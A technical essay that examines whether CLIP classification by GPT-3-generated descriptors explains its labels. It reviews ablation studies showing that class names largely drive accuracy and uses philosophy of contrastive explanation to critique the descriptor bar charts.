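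In this sense Menon and Vondrick do average log probabilities, but pᵢ is the probability that prompt i is the one text in the pool that belongs with the image, not the probability that its descriptor pertains to the image. The pᵢ sum to 1 across the pool, so the probabilities for "eggs" and "salsa" can't both be close to 1, even when both are plainly in the burrito. They could both be close to 1 if each measured only whether its own descriptor pertains to the image.

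*Improved Zero-Shot Classification by Adapting VLMs with Text Descriptions* (Saha, Van Horn and Maji, 2024) averages the probabilities pᵢ instead of their logarithms because this was more robust in initial experiments than alternatives such as the geometric mean. For a pool like this one, the geometric mean ranks the classes in the same order as classification by description.

Gannamaneni and colleagues also apply the softmax before averaging, and note that this makes the classifier non-linear because prompts closer to the image get more weight. If the burrito's displayed scores were used as exponents, "eggs" at 32.2 would get about 4.5 times the weight of "cheese" at 30.7. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the change raised the F1 score for recognising a goatee from 0.16 to 0.28, while the score for baldness fell from 0.30 to 0.29. The bars in a chart of these probabilities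 would still average to the class score, so the sum claim would still hold. But no single vector per class could reproduce the labels, and every bar would depend on all the other prompts in the pool.

A classifier can instead use the highest descriptor score in each class. A single phrase would then determine each class's score, giving the shortest possible explanation, but this lowers accuracy. Over eleven datasets, Roth and colleagues measured 54.74% for the maximum, 56.05% for the mean and 55.01% for plain CLIP. Menon and Vondrick also report that the maximum does worse, but their four figures for it are identical to those for descriptions from WordNet, a lexical database, so one set is probably a copying error.

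### The class name in every bar

The standard prompts all contain the class name. Write t₀ for the embedding of the name alone ("hen") and rᵢ for the remainder tᵢ − t₀, which is whatever changes when the prompt becomes "hen, which has two legs". Each bar then has two parts, v·tᵢ = v·t₀ + v·rᵢ, and so does the class score:

s(c, x) = v·t₀ + v·r̄, where r̄ is the average of the remainders.

The name term v·t₀ is the score that ordinary CLIP would give the class from its bare name. Every bar includes it in full, and averaging does not reduce it. Menon and Vondrick's chart shows only the totals, with no bar for the name alone. If the bare name "breakfast burrito" scored 30.5 on the example image, the seven descriptors would add between 0.2 and 1.7 points each. If it scored 25, they would add between 5.7 and 7.2, and the bars would look the same.

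The lead of one class over another splits in the same way:

s(a, x) − s(b, x) = v·(t₀ᵃ − t₀ᵇ) + v·(r̄ᵃ − r̄ᵇ).

Classification by description picks a different class from bare-name CLIP only if the remainders favour that class by more than the names favour CLIP's choice. For the airliner that CLIP labelled "albatross", the names favoured the bird, so the remainders must have outweighed them. When the two methods agree, we can't tell from the chart whether the descriptors made any difference. Later experiments with name-free prompts address that question.

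Even the remainder rᵢ reflects more than the descriptor. The text encoder processes the whole sentence at once, so rᵢ also depends on the words "which has", the sentence's length and how the phrase interacts with the class name. It also depends on the baseline, since "hen" and "a photo of a hen" have different embeddings. Random words after the class name produce remainders too, and Roth and colleagues found that such words can raise accuracy about as much as GPT-3's descriptors.

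*LLMs as Visual Explainers* argues that averaging reduces noise in the embedding of the class name, which is one way this could happen. Suppose the remainders all have length ρ and point in unrelated directions. Their average then has a length of about ρ/√n, so with sixteen prompts it is about a quarter as long as a single remainder. The averaged embedding is then mostly the name, plus any direction that the remainders share. The bars would be slightly different measurements of how well the image fits the word "hen".

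Ma and colleagues separate the class name from the descriptors by changing the prompts. Exactly one text per class contains the name, for example "An image of apple pie.", and the others are name-free prompts such as "crispy brown crust" and "graham cracker crust". Because the name is probably the most informative text, they doubt that a plain average is appropriate. They multiply the score of the text containing the name by an adjustable weight, and the name-free prompts share a total weight of 1. The class score is still a weighted sum of similarities, and therefore linear in v, but the name's contribution now has its own bar.

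## How to read a high score as a reason for the label

A user who looks at the chart for "hen" and asks the reason for that label may want to know whether the photograph supports it, which depends on the photograph and on what hens look like. The user may also want to know what made the classifier output "hen", which depends on the classifier. A chart can be good evidence about one of these questions and poor evidence about the other.

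### Justification and explanation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour, but the government's real motive may be that some of its members have invested in a seller of low-sugar drinks. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, whom the entry quotes, thinks there is only one notion of a reason, which people use to answer both whether anything favours an action and what moved the person to act. If the government did act to reduce obesity, the fact that the tax will help do so answers both questions. An earlier entry in the encyclopedia applies the distinction between justifying and explaining to attitudes as well as actions, which makes it more relevant to labels.

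Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same distinction for computer programs. A justification shows why a decision is good but need not describe how the program reached it. Menon and Vondrick do not separate justification from explanation. They begin with how a person would "justify" the answer "hen" and call the bars in their charts a "justification", but they also conclude that the high-scoring descriptors show why the model picked a category. The stripes in a photograph of a tiger justify the label "tiger" whatever the classifier computed, but they explain the label only if the dependence claim holds.

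Evidence for a fact need not be its cause. *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), by the philosopher Peter Lipton, uses the example of a star moving away from us. The star's speed explains the red shift in its light, and the red shift is part of our evidence for the speed. Similarly, being a tiger explains why an animal has stripes, and the stripes are evidence that it is a tiger. Neither relation involves the classifier, so a person can be certain of both and still not know what produced the label.

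A label can also have an explanation but no good justification. If the classifier labels a goose "hen", some computation explains the output. The goose's two legs and feathers count in favour of "hen", but its long neck and webbed feet are stronger evidence against it. A descriptor chart omits the long neck and webbed feet because it lists only features that hens are supposed to have.

### What a score is high compared with

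CLIP similarities between photographs and sentences fall in a narrow band. In the burrito display, the bars for all four classes run from 21.6 to 32.2, or about 0.22 to 0.32 as cosines, so the lowest score is still two thirds of the highest. A bar that starts at zero therefore looks long whether or not the phrase fits. In *Enhancing Visual Classification using Comparative Descriptors*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024) discard a descriptor if its similarity to the average image embedding of its class is below both 0.3 and the similarity of the plain prompt "A photo of a {class}".

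One natural reference is the class's own mean. Suppose a class has n descriptors and a class score of s, so the descriptor scores add up to ns. If a user deletes descriptor d, with score φ_d, the new class score is (ns − φ_d)/(n − 1), and the change is

(ns − φ_d)/(n − 1) − s = (s − φ_d)/(n − 1).

Removing phrase d from a class's list lowers the class score if φ_d is above the mean and raises it if φ_d is below. A feature that is plainly in the photograph can therefore count against the label if its phrase scores below the mean.

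In this invented example, "hen" has four descriptors with a mean of 0.266, and its closest rival, "partridge", scores 0.264.

| Phrase deleted from the hen list | Its score | Hen score without it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red, brown or white feathers" | 0.281 | 0.261 | partridge |
| "a beak" | 0.270 | 0.265 | hen |
| "a red comb" | 0.262 | 0.267 | hen |
| "two legs" | 0.251 | 0.271 | hen |

Deleting the feathers descriptor flips the label. Deleting "two legs" increases the hen's lead from 0.002 to 0.007, even though both legs are in full view. Here, deleting the lowest-scoring descriptor changes the class score exactly as much as deleting the highest-scoring one, but in the opposite direction, although Lee and colleagues write that a higher similarity score means a greater influence on the decision.

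More generally, if a class with n descriptors and score s leads by L, deleting descriptor d makes it lose the label only when the descriptor's score, φ_d, is greater than s + (n − 1)L. For the hen, this threshold is 0.266 + 3 × 0.002 = 0.272, and only the feathers exceed it. The burrito has seven descriptors, a class score of 31.4 and a lead of 3.2 points, so its threshold is 50.6, far above any score displayed. No single descriptor was decisive for the burrito, although its chart looks no different in kind from the hen's.

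As in the zebra example, deleting a phrase doesn't show what would happen if the feature were missing from the picture. Suppose that hiding the hen's feathers lowered that score from 0.281 to 0.265, that hiding its legs lowered the "two legs" score from 0.251 to 0.245, and that no other score changed. The effect of each phrase on the hen's class score then depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | "red, brown or white feathers" | "two legs" |
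|---|---|---|
| With a descriptor score of zero | +0.070 | +0.063 |
| With the phrase off the list | +0.005 | −0.005 |
| With the feature hidden in the photograph | +0.004 | +0.0015 |

All the figures are correct, yet "two legs" counts for the label in two rows and against it in the other. A user who wants to know why this photograph got this label needs the last row, which requires a second photograph. The chart provides only the first two rows, which rank the phrases in the same order as the bars. Hiding features could produce a different order, because a phrase with a high bar may score nearly as well when its feature is hidden.

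### Why this label and not another

Peter Lipton argues that many questions about causes are contrastive, meaning they ask why one thing happened rather than another. In *Making a Difference*, he gives the example of a famine in India. The drought may explain why the famine happened that year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why India had a famine and other countries did not. Lipton calls what happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil", terms that Miller adopts. On Lipton's account, a good answer cites something that caused the fact and has no counterpart in the case of the foil. If a sprinter took steroids, this explains why he beat a runner who took none, but not why he beat one who also took them.

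Some philosophers deny that every why-question has a foil, an alternative that the fact is contrasted with. Miller reports Van Bouwel and Weber's view that people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity and want the full chain of causes. The dispute matters less for these classifiers because the label is by definition the class with the highest score. A classifier chooses "hen" only if "hen" scores higher than "partridge" and every other candidate, so any explanation of the label has to account for a difference between classes.

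Miller's example is an imaginary program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. Its explanation for labelling a picture a spider and not a beetle is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. The explanation can leave out the eyes and wings. The program can compare the two classes feature by feature because Miller's table gives a value for every feature in every class.

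Descriptor lists don't line up in this way. The burrito has seven phrases and the ceviche five, and nothing pairs "a flour tortilla" with "marinated in citrus juice". The lead of one class over another is exact, but there are several exact ways to divide it among the descriptors. Suppose the three descriptors of "partridge" in the example above are "streaked brown plumage" (0.273), "a short tail" (0.262) and "a round body" (0.257). A user can subtract the partridge's class score from the score of each hen phrase, which gives +0.017 for the feathers, +0.006 for the beak, −0.002 for the comb and −0.013 for the legs. These average to the lead of 0.002. The user can also subtract the score of each partridge phrase from the hen's class score, which gives −0.007, +0.004 and +0.009, and these also average 0.002. The hen won mainly because of its feathers according to the first calculation, but mainly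 because "a round body" fitted badly according to the second.

Lipton says that fact and foil will seldom if ever differ in only one cause. He adds that a full theory would have to cover differences that work against each other, but he leaves this related problem open. In such cases, the average determines which class wins, but not which of the differences to give as the reason.

Menon and Vondrick offer a kind of contrast by placing a red chart for the class that plain CLIP chose next to the blue chart for their own label. Miller's objection to much earlier work applies here too, that two complete explanations side by side are not a contrastive explanation because the reader still has to find the difference between them. The red chart may also show the wrong class for comparison. Plain CLIP chose "albatross" for the airliner, but the runner-up by class score could have been another kind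 of aircraft, and then the user would learn nothing from the albatross chart about the closest competitor.

### The tiger's stripes and the albatross

Menon and Vondrick write that we can know an image was labelled a tiger "because the model saw its stripes rather than its tail". This doesn't follow from a high score for "stripes" and a lower one for "tail", even if every score tracks its feature perfectly, which is an assumption examined in a later section. Here are invented scores for a photograph of a tiger, with two descriptors per class. One of the classes, tiger cat, is a striped domestic cat.

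| Class | "stripes" | "golden fur" | "long tail" | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | 0.300 | not listed | 0.280 | 0.290 |
| tiger cat | 0.302 | not listed | 0.270 | 0.286 |
| lion | not listed | 0.268 | 0.279 | 0.2735 |

"Stripes" is the tiger's highest bar, but the tiger cat scores slightly higher on stripes, so they can't explain why the classifier chose "tiger" over "tiger cat". The tail explains it, contributing +0.005 to a lead of 0.004, while the stripes contribute −0.001. Against the lion, if one pairs the stripes with the golden fur, the stripes account for 0.016 of the 0.0165 lead and the tail for almost nothing. The chart for "tiger" is identical in both comparisons, so a user who sees only that chart can't tell whether the stripes or the tail made the difference. Whether the classifier chose "tiger" because of the stripes "rather than its tail" depends on which other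 class the tiger is compared with, and Menon and Vondrick don't name one.

The bars for different phrases may also differ for reasons unrelated to the photograph. If "long tail" scored about 0.25 on nearly every picture of an animal and "stripes" about 0.29, the "stripes" bar would be higher even for a tiger with faint stripes and a prominent tail. A user would have to see how a phrase scores on other photographs to know whether its score on this one is unusual.

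Menon and Vondrick's model computes an average score for each class and picks the highest, so in their airliner example "albatross" lost because its average was lower than that of "airliner". They say that the model avoids CLIP's mistake "because it cannot produce a compatible justification" for "albatross", and that it rejects the label because it can't identify bird-like features. But the algorithm has no threshold below which a class lacks a compatible justification, and it never rejects a class for having low scores.

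A losing class can have high bars. In the hen example, the partridge's best phrase scores 0.273, higher than three of the hen's four phrases. In the food display, the ceviche's five bars are all between 27.6 and 28.7. If a user removed "breakfast burrito" from the four candidate labels, the classifier would label the same photograph "ceviche" and show the same five bars as its reasons. A photograph of something not on the list of labels would also get a label and a chart.

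The statement may still be a good justification for not calling the airliner an albatross, since an aircraft has no beak or feathers. But that reason comes from looking at the picture, and it would be just as good if the low bird scores had some other cause.

### Features that rival classes share

GPT-3 put "cash register" on the lists for both "shoe store" and "barber shop". A cash register in the photograph supports both labels over "beach", but it doesn't help to choose between the two shops. The philosopher Elliott Sober states the general principle that a hypothesis can't explain why E happened rather than A if it makes E no more probable than A. Yet "cash register" could still have the highest bar in the chart for "shoe store".

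A phrase shared by two classes can decide the label when their descriptor lists differ in length. If the lists have the same length n and the phrase scores the same in both, it shrinks the winner's lead without changing the winner, and deleting it from both lists multiplies the lead by n/(n − 1). But suppose "shoe store" has two descriptors, the cash register at 0.280 and another at 0.260, while "barber shop" has four, the cash register at 0.280 and others at 0.268, 0.266 and 0.264. The means are 0.270 and 0.2695, so the classifier picks "shoe store". Without the cash register, the means are 0.260 and 0.266, and it picks "barber shop". The shared phrase decides the label here only because it makes up half of one list and a quarter of the other. In the standard method, the phrase's scores for the two classes would usually differ as well.

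Lee and colleagues try to exclude shared features when generating the descriptors. They noticed that CLIP mostly errs by confusing a class with a few similar ones. On CUB, the bird dataset, ViT-B/32 put the correct species first for 51.36% of the images but in its top five for 83.48%. For each target class, they therefore find the classes whose names have the most similar text embeddings and ask GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-3, for features that distinguish the target from each of them. The features from all the comparisons form the target's list of descriptors, and the classifier averages their scores as before.

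Averaged over 13 datasets, accuracy was 57.55% for plain CLIP, 59.05% for Menon and Vondrick's method with lists from GPT-4o, and 59.97% for comparative descriptors. Applying the cut-off described earlier and limiting the number of descriptors raised the last figure to 62.37%, but this step uses labelled images. Comparative lists are longer, and when Lee and colleagues picked five descriptors at random from each list, the advantage over the ordinary lists shrank from 0.92 points to 0.35. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the number of phrases. The comparative phrases do separate the classes better, since accuracy without class names was 34.67%, against 23.74% for the ordinary lists.

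The resulting chart is still not a contrastive explanation. The target's list mixes phrases from comparisons with between 5 and 20 other classes, and all of them count toward the average, whichever class comes second. A phrase that separates tigers from leopards gets a bar even when the user wants to know why the label isn't "lion". To answer that question, a program could record which comparison produced each phrase and show only the phrases written for tigers and lions, although the label would still depend on the phrases it left out.

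Lee and colleagues found that their filter, which selects descriptors by score, tends to keep near-duplicates, such as "short, rounded ear" and "small, rounded ears". A user who sees two high bars in the chart might count two reasons, although both descriptors refer to the same feature.

### Wrong labels and user studies

GPT-3 writes the list for every class before the classifier sees any photograph, so a wrong label comes with phrases as fluent and sensible as those of a right one. Some of the wrong label's phrases may even be true of the picture. Menon and Vondrick searched for the images that best matched "lion, which has tawny or golden fur", and two of the top ten were Chow Chows, dogs with fur of that colour. If the classifier labelled such a dog "lion", the user would see a high score beside a correct description of its coat. Menon and Vondrick suspect that the breed's Chinese name,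 which contains the word for lion, contributes to this match. They report that the other lion descriptors don't retrieve these dogs, so a careful user might notice that only one phrase fits. But that user would be checking the list against the picture, which doesn't require the scores.

User studies of related systems test whether explanations that name features help people, though they measure slightly different things. Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a concept bottleneck model to find defects in manufactured objects and list the concepts that contributed most to its verdict. In 582 responses, participants rated its explanations effective in 73.5% of cases and misleading in 3.1%. For a vision-language model that writes its explanations as free text, the figures were 60.7% and 11.7%. These ratings measure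 plausibility and don't show whether participants could tell the model's correct verdicts from its mistakes.

The study in *CoProNN* (2024) comes closer to that. Participants identified the species in ten images. A model suggested an answer for each, and two of its suggestions were wrong. A control group saw only the suggestions, while the other group also saw explanations based on named concepts, including misleading ones for the two errors. People with explanations accepted 23.53% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 29.27% in the control group. They averaged 8.24 correct answers out of ten, compared with 8.05 for the control group.

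*CoProNN* concludes that the explanations enable users to identify wrong predictions, but the evidence is weak. The groups differed by 0.12 wrong suggestions per person (0.47 against 0.59), with standard deviations of about 0.6 in both. The reported percentages are consistent with groups of 34 and 41 people, which would make the standard error of the difference about 0.14. This is larger than the difference, so chance could easily have produced the result.

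Agarwal, Semenov and Lotter (2023), in *Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words*, tested whether words derived from a classifier could teach people its task. They trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings to separate malignant from benign skin lesions, then approximated its weight vector with a weighted sum of the embeddings of 14 general adjectives. The highest-weighted words for malignant included "low contrast" and "coarse", and those for benign included "smooth" and "round". Twelve people without medical training classified 50 images, half of them malignant, before and after reading the top three words for each class. Their accuracy rose from 52.2% to 62.0%, and nine of the twelve improved. On a similar task with breast masses, eleven people scored 48.4% without the words and 52.4% with them, neither better than guessing.

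No control group repeated the task without the words, so practice might account for some of the improvement. To check, Agarwal and colleagues compared the two halves of each session. Accuracy on the skin lesions went from 52.7% to 51.7% within the first session and from 60.7% to 63.3% within the second, so most of the rise came between the sessions, when participants received the words.

The adjectives helped participants even though they describe very little of the classifier. For skin lesions, the cosine similarity between the classifier's actual weights and the approximation built from the adjectives was only 0.10, so the adjectives capture about 1% (0.10 squared) of the weight vector's squared length. The adjective "asymmetric" even counted towards benign, although asymmetric lesions are more often malignant. "Coarse" and "smooth" may have helped participants because they describe real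 differences between melanomas and harmless lesions, whether or not the classifier relied on those differences.

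## Whether the descriptors or the class name decide the label

Every prompt in the standard method contains a class name and a descriptor, so a high score for "hen, which has two legs" could come from the word "hen", the descriptor or both. Researchers have tried to separate the two effects by testing different prompts on the same photographs. They keep or remove the class name, and they give each class either its own descriptors or wrong ones. If the descriptors decide the label, wrong descriptors should greatly reduce accuracy, and removing the name should reduce it only a little. If the name decides the label, the reverse should happen.

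### Names and descriptors on bird photographs

Pham, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PEEB*, tried all four combinations with Menon and Vondrick's classifier on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species. They made the descriptors wrong by swapping each one with a descriptor from an arbitrary other class.

| | Class name in the prompt | No class name |
|---|---|---|
| Right descriptors | 53.78% | 5.89% |
| Wrong descriptors | 52.88% | 0.59% |

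Removing the class name from the prompt lowers accuracy by 47.9 points, while keeping the name and using wrong descriptors lowers it by 0.9. Even with wrong descriptors, the classifier keeps about half of its 1.76-point gain over plain CLIP, which gets only the class names and scored 52.02%. The right descriptors do contain information about the species, but it hardly affects accuracy when the name is present. Without names, accuracy is ten times as high with the right descriptors as with the wrong ones, which give results close to guessing (0.5%).

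In one of Pham and colleagues' examples, the classifier labels a photograph "Blue Jay" and gives the same label after the descriptors are swapped. The bar chart for the second result would list the features of other birds as reasons for that label. The swap can detect a classifier that does depend on its descriptors, since it cut the accuracy of their own classifier, which doesn't use class names, from 64.33% to 0.88%.

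They also kept the descriptors but replaced the common names with scientific ones, so that "Painted Bunting" became "Passerina ciris". Accuracy fell from 53.78% to 7.66%. (The introduction to *PEEB* gives 5.95%, but its results table lists that figure for plain CLIP.) It also fell from 41.01% to 6.27% on NABirds and from 17.57% to 2.87% on iNaturalist, two other collections of bird photographs. The scientific names refer to the same birds and the descriptors had not changed, so the loss must come from how poorly CLIP links the scientific names to the birds.

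A test with human annotations gave a similar result, so errors by GPT-3 can't be the whole explanation. *VL-Taboo* (Vogel, Shvetsova and colleagues, 2022) used the attributes that people had recorded for each CUB photograph. The model had to choose between two prompts. One named the right species but listed only attributes missing from the photograph, and the other named a wrong species but listed only attributes present in it. CLIP usually preferred the right name with the wrong attributes. OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart trained on public data, and FLAVA, a model with a different training method, did too, although FLAVA's preference weakened somewhat as the prompts listed more attributes. The setup was not quite Menon and Vondrick's classifier, which averages over several prompts instead of putting all the attributes into one sentence.

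Class names may have so much influence because they are common in the training data. Vogel and colleagues counted ImageNet's class names in the 400 million captions that OpenCLIP learned from and found that most appeared between 100 and 100,000 times. A model that has seen thousands of captioned pictures of lions can link the word directly to their appearance, without first learning about manes and golden fur. *MADS* (2025), which classifies images using encyclopedia articles, likewise concludes that methods based on generated descriptions rely heavily on class names the model already knows.

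### Random words after the class name

Roth and colleagues kept the class name and replaced the descriptors with nonsense. Their classifier, WaffleCLIP, uses 30 prompts per class of the form "A photo of a {class}, which has {random text}", where the random text is either unrelated words ("foot loud") or strings of characters ("jmhj, !J#m"). Over eight datasets, WaffleCLIP's average accuracy was 58.57%, compared with 58.56% for GPT-3's descriptors in the same template.

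They also tested several ways of scrambling the real descriptors:

| Text after the class name | Average of eight datasets | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.34% | 62.01% | 51.28% |
| GPT-3's descriptors for the class | 58.56% | 63.12% | 52.47% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% | 63.31% | 52.38% |
| One random list of descriptors, the same for every class | 58.16% | 62.89% | 52.64% |
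| The class's descriptors with their words shuffled | 57.55% | 62.57% | 52.18% |
| Descriptors drawn at random for each class | 56.82% | 61.37% | 52.42% |
| The same, with five times as many | 58.02% | 62.81% | 52.66% |
| The complete list of another class | 55.03% | 59.62% | 52.52% |

On the bird dataset, all seven kinds of added text beat the bare prompt by about a point and are within half a point of each other. These results don't suggest that the meaning of the text matters. Results on the other datasets are less uniform.

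WaffleCLIP has an advantage in the comparison because it averages over 30 prompts, while GPT-3's lists have about six descriptors per class. The single random list shared by all classes is a fairer control because it has the usual number of descriptors. It scored 58.16%, 0.4 points below the real lists, with a standard deviation of about one point between random draws. If we take these averages at face value, two thirds of the 1.22-point gain remains when every class has the same descriptors. The rest may come from the content of the real descriptors or from chance. Real descriptors also scored slightly higher than random text with the larger ViT-L/14 version of CLIP (69.14% against 68.95%) and with the ResNet-50 version (54.77% against 54.20%).

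The gain is also smaller than it first appeared. Menon and Vondrick's classifier was 4.51 points more accurate on ImageNet than CLIP with the bare class name. When Roth and colleagues put "A photo of a" before the name in both classifiers, the descriptors raised accuracy from 62.01% to 63.12%, or 1.11 points. Most of the original improvement therefore came from using a sentence instead of a bare name.

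An appendix by Menon and Vondrick gives similar evidence. When both classifiers used CLIP's 80 handwritten templates, the descriptors added 0.28 to 0.47 points of accuracy across four versions of CLIP. In all four, the templates without descriptors were more accurate than the descriptors without the templates.

One suggested explanation for why random words help is that averaging over many prompts gives a steadier estimate of what the class name means. Roth and colleagues tested whether any noise would do by adding it directly to each class name's embedding and averaging 30 noisy copies. This brought no benefit, as expected, because small, evenly spread noise cancels in the average and leaves the original embedding. Random words must instead help by making the text encoder process the name in different sentences.

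### Evidence that the words still matter

When classes were given other classes' descriptors, average accuracy fell to 55.03%, more than two points below the classifier with no descriptors, so the text after the class name does affect CLIP's decisions. The drop was concentrated in a few datasets. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images with ten kinds of land use, accuracy fell from 43.29% to 33.63%, while on photographs of pets it fell only from 86.54% to 86.28%.

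Roth and colleagues explain that descriptor lists often contain words specific to their class, so a swapped list shifts the whole prompt set towards one wrong class. Descriptors drawn at random from many lists shift it in different directions, and their effects cancel as the list grows. This explanation is consistent with how averages behave and with the table, where five times as many random descriptors recover most of the lost accuracy.

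Accuracy is 3.5 points lower with swapped descriptor lists than with the correct ones, but adding the correct lists to the class name raises it by only 1.2 points. The correct descriptors may be redundant. The embedding of "hen" probably already reflects feathers and a beak, so mentioning them adds little, whereas mentioning a stop sign adds something new. If so, descriptors influence the score, but the correct ones are mostly unnecessary for getting the label right.

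Roth and colleagues also counted the images whose labels changed from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, when they added text to CLIP's prompts. GPT-3's descriptors changed considerably more labels than random text, even on EuroSAT and the food dataset, where random text gave higher accuracy. The two kinds of text therefore affect individual images differently, although they give almost the same average accuracy. The additional changes went in both directions, so many of them made a correct label wrong.

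They also argue that random text and GPT-3's descriptors are complementary, because combining them raises accuracy from 58.57% to 60.21%. But the combined version also adds a word for the general subject of the dataset, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle". Random text with the subject word but no descriptors scores 59.47%, so the descriptors account for 0.74 points of the increase. On three other datasets, of flowers, aircraft and cars, the descriptors lowered average accuracy from 51.78% to 51.67%.

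The subject word alone raises plain CLIP's accuracy from 57.34% to 58.96%, more than GPT-3's descriptors do. The word is the same for every class in a dataset, so it names no distinguishing feature, but it can clarify an ambiguous name like "boxer". Its meaning may not explain all of the gain, because an unrelated word helped almost as much on the satellite images. "Land use" raised accuracy there from 40.78% to 48.86%, and "food" raised it to 47.81%.

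### Descriptors without the class name

In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, Gare, Shi and colleagues tested CLIP on ImageNet with and without class names in the prompts. The ResNet-50 version of CLIP reached 55.31% accuracy with class names alone and 59.47% with class names and GPT-3's descriptors. With the descriptors alone, accuracy fell to 15.50%.

Guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time, so the descriptors carry a good deal of information about the class. But using the descriptors alone, the classifier mislabels more than five images in six. The drop was similar on four other versions of ImageNet, including one made of sketches, where accuracy fell from 33.75% to 9.60%.

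Removing the class name may be an unfair test of the descriptors, since some of them, like the mouse's "long tail", only make sense relative to a class. CLIP might use such phrases well when the name is present, even if its accuracy is poor without the name. A better test is to keep the name and make the descriptors wrong. This lowered accuracy by 0.9 points in one study of the birds, had no effect in the other, and lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on ImageNet.

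Gare and colleagues reply that CLIP can do better with bare phrases if the phrases are chosen using images. They computed the similarity of every phrase in a large pool to the training images, then trained a linear classifier on these scores to learn which phrases indicate which class. For each class, they kept the five phrases with the largest weights. To classify a new image, they averaged its similarity to each class's five phrases, with equal weights and no class names.

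| Name-free prompts | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-3's own list for each class | 15.50% |
| Five phrases per class, selected from all of GPT-3's lists | 19.40% |
| Five phrases per class, selected from a larger pool | 23.80% |
| The full larger pool, with learned weights | 45.53% |

They conclude that selection, not vocabulary, makes the phrases informative. The first two rows support part of this, since reassigning the same phrases adds 3.9 points. But vocabulary matters much more without the limit of five. With learned weights, the full GPT-3 pool reached only 18.06%, while the larger pool, drawn from two collections of visual attributes, reached 45.53% under the same procedure.

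The improvement also comes from labelled images, which GPT-3's lists don't use. A phrase can be selected because its score happens to be high on photographs of a class, even if it doesn't describe them. In a separate experiment, Gare and colleagues trained a linear classifier on images' similarities to 1,024 random strings instead of real phrases. It reached 65.37% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.05% for real phrases and 73.10% for the image embeddings themselves. Training can therefore extract most of the class information from similarities to meaningless strings.

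Selected phrases classify better than GPT-3's lists when the prompts omit class names, but the advantage almost disappears when the names are included. Without names, the selected phrases led by 3.9 or 8.3 points, depending on the pool they came from. With names, five selected phrases per class gave 59.53% accuracy, against 59.47% for GPT-3's lists. Using 100 phrases per class raised accuracy with names to 60.80%, but Gare and colleagues attribute much of any such gain to prompt ensembling.

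*Beyond Accuracy* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested descriptors without class names. It represented each image by its similarities to all the descriptors in a set, then checked whether images that were close together in this representation were also close according to DINOv2, a network trained on images without text. Real descriptors matched DINOv2 better than random ones did, although both gave similar accuracy when combined with class names. The class names themselves matched it best. The descriptors thus capture some visual structure that random text misses, but CLIP's classification accuracy barely reflects it.

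### Strawberries in black and white

GPT-3 writes the descriptors without access to the images, so they can only fit a class's typical appearance. Its list for "strawberry" includes a small red fruit and green leaves, but every strawberry in the sketch version of ImageNet is a colourless line drawing. Gare and colleagues argue that such descriptors "actively vote against every strawberry in the dataset", and that phrases like "heart-shaped" and "dotted" would suit the drawings better.

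This is a convincing criticism of the explanation. If the classifier labels a pencil drawing "strawberry", a bar for "small, red fruit" shows a false reason, however long the bar is. The accuracy figures give less support to the claim that the descriptors mislead the classifier. Adding descriptors to the class names raised accuracy on the sketches from 31.58% to 33.75%. Descriptors without names were 62% as accurate on the sketches as on ImageNet (9.60% against 15.50%), while names alone were 57% as accurate.

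These are averages over 1,000 classes, so the effect on strawberries may differ. Still, if the classifier relied heavily on colour words, adding them to its prompts for colourless drawings should have lowered its accuracy. Its accuracy rose instead, which is easier to explain if the descriptors mainly act as extra wording around the class name.

### One class name and several name-free descriptors

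Removing the class name makes the task very hard, and repeating it in every prompt hides what the descriptors do. Ma and colleagues avoid both problems by using one weighted prompt for the name and separate prompts without the name for the descriptors. Because the name appears only once, random text can't improve the estimate of the name.

They also choose the descriptors differently. For each image, CLIP first uses the class names to pick the three most likely classes, and the final decision is between these three. The program looks up how similar each phrase in a pool is, on average, to training images of each class. For each of the three classes, it selects the five phrases whose average similarity to that class most exceeds their similarity to the other two. For example, "sailing through the air" might separate an albatross from a penguin, while "is a seabird" would not.

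The table combines results for CLIP ViT-B/32 from the published paper and its extended version. Every column of figures except the first uses one class name and several phrases that don't contain it.

| Dataset | Name only | GPT-3's lists | GPT-3's phrases assigned at random | Five selected phrases | Five selected from a random pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.87% | 61.99% | 61.88% | 62.57% | 62.18% |
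| CUB (birds) | 51.69% | 51.79% | 52.00% | 53.80% | 52.31% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 40.92% | 43.31% | 41.46% | 49.89% | 40.82% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 39.01% | 39.91% | 38.98% | 42.64% | 40.44% |
| DTD (textures) | 43.09% | 43.09% | 43.24% | 47.23% | 44.73% |
| Flowers102 | 62.81% | 62.97% | 62.81% | 66.37% | 66.12% |

Adding GPT-3's descriptors to the class name raises accuracy by only 0.12 points on ImageNet and 0.10 on the bird images. On the birds, phrases assigned to random classes do slightly better. GPT-3's descriptors help more on the satellite images and the scenes. Ma and colleagues report each method at its best weight for the name, which favours all of them. A method with useless descriptors can match plain CLIP by giving the name a very large weight, so gains near zero are about the worst result the table could show.

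The selected phrases do better on every dataset, and Ma and colleagues conclude that classification benefits from the meaning of descriptions if one selects them correctly. The last column weakens that conclusion for the flowers, where the same selection from a random pool achieves 3.31 of the 3.56 points gained. Almost all of that gain therefore comes from the selection procedure and the labelled images that guide it. The random pool accounts for less than a third of the gain on the birds and none of it on the satellite images, so the case for meaning is stronger on those two datasets. However, the satellite dataset, EuroSAT, has no separate training set, so some of the images that guided the selection may also have been in the test.

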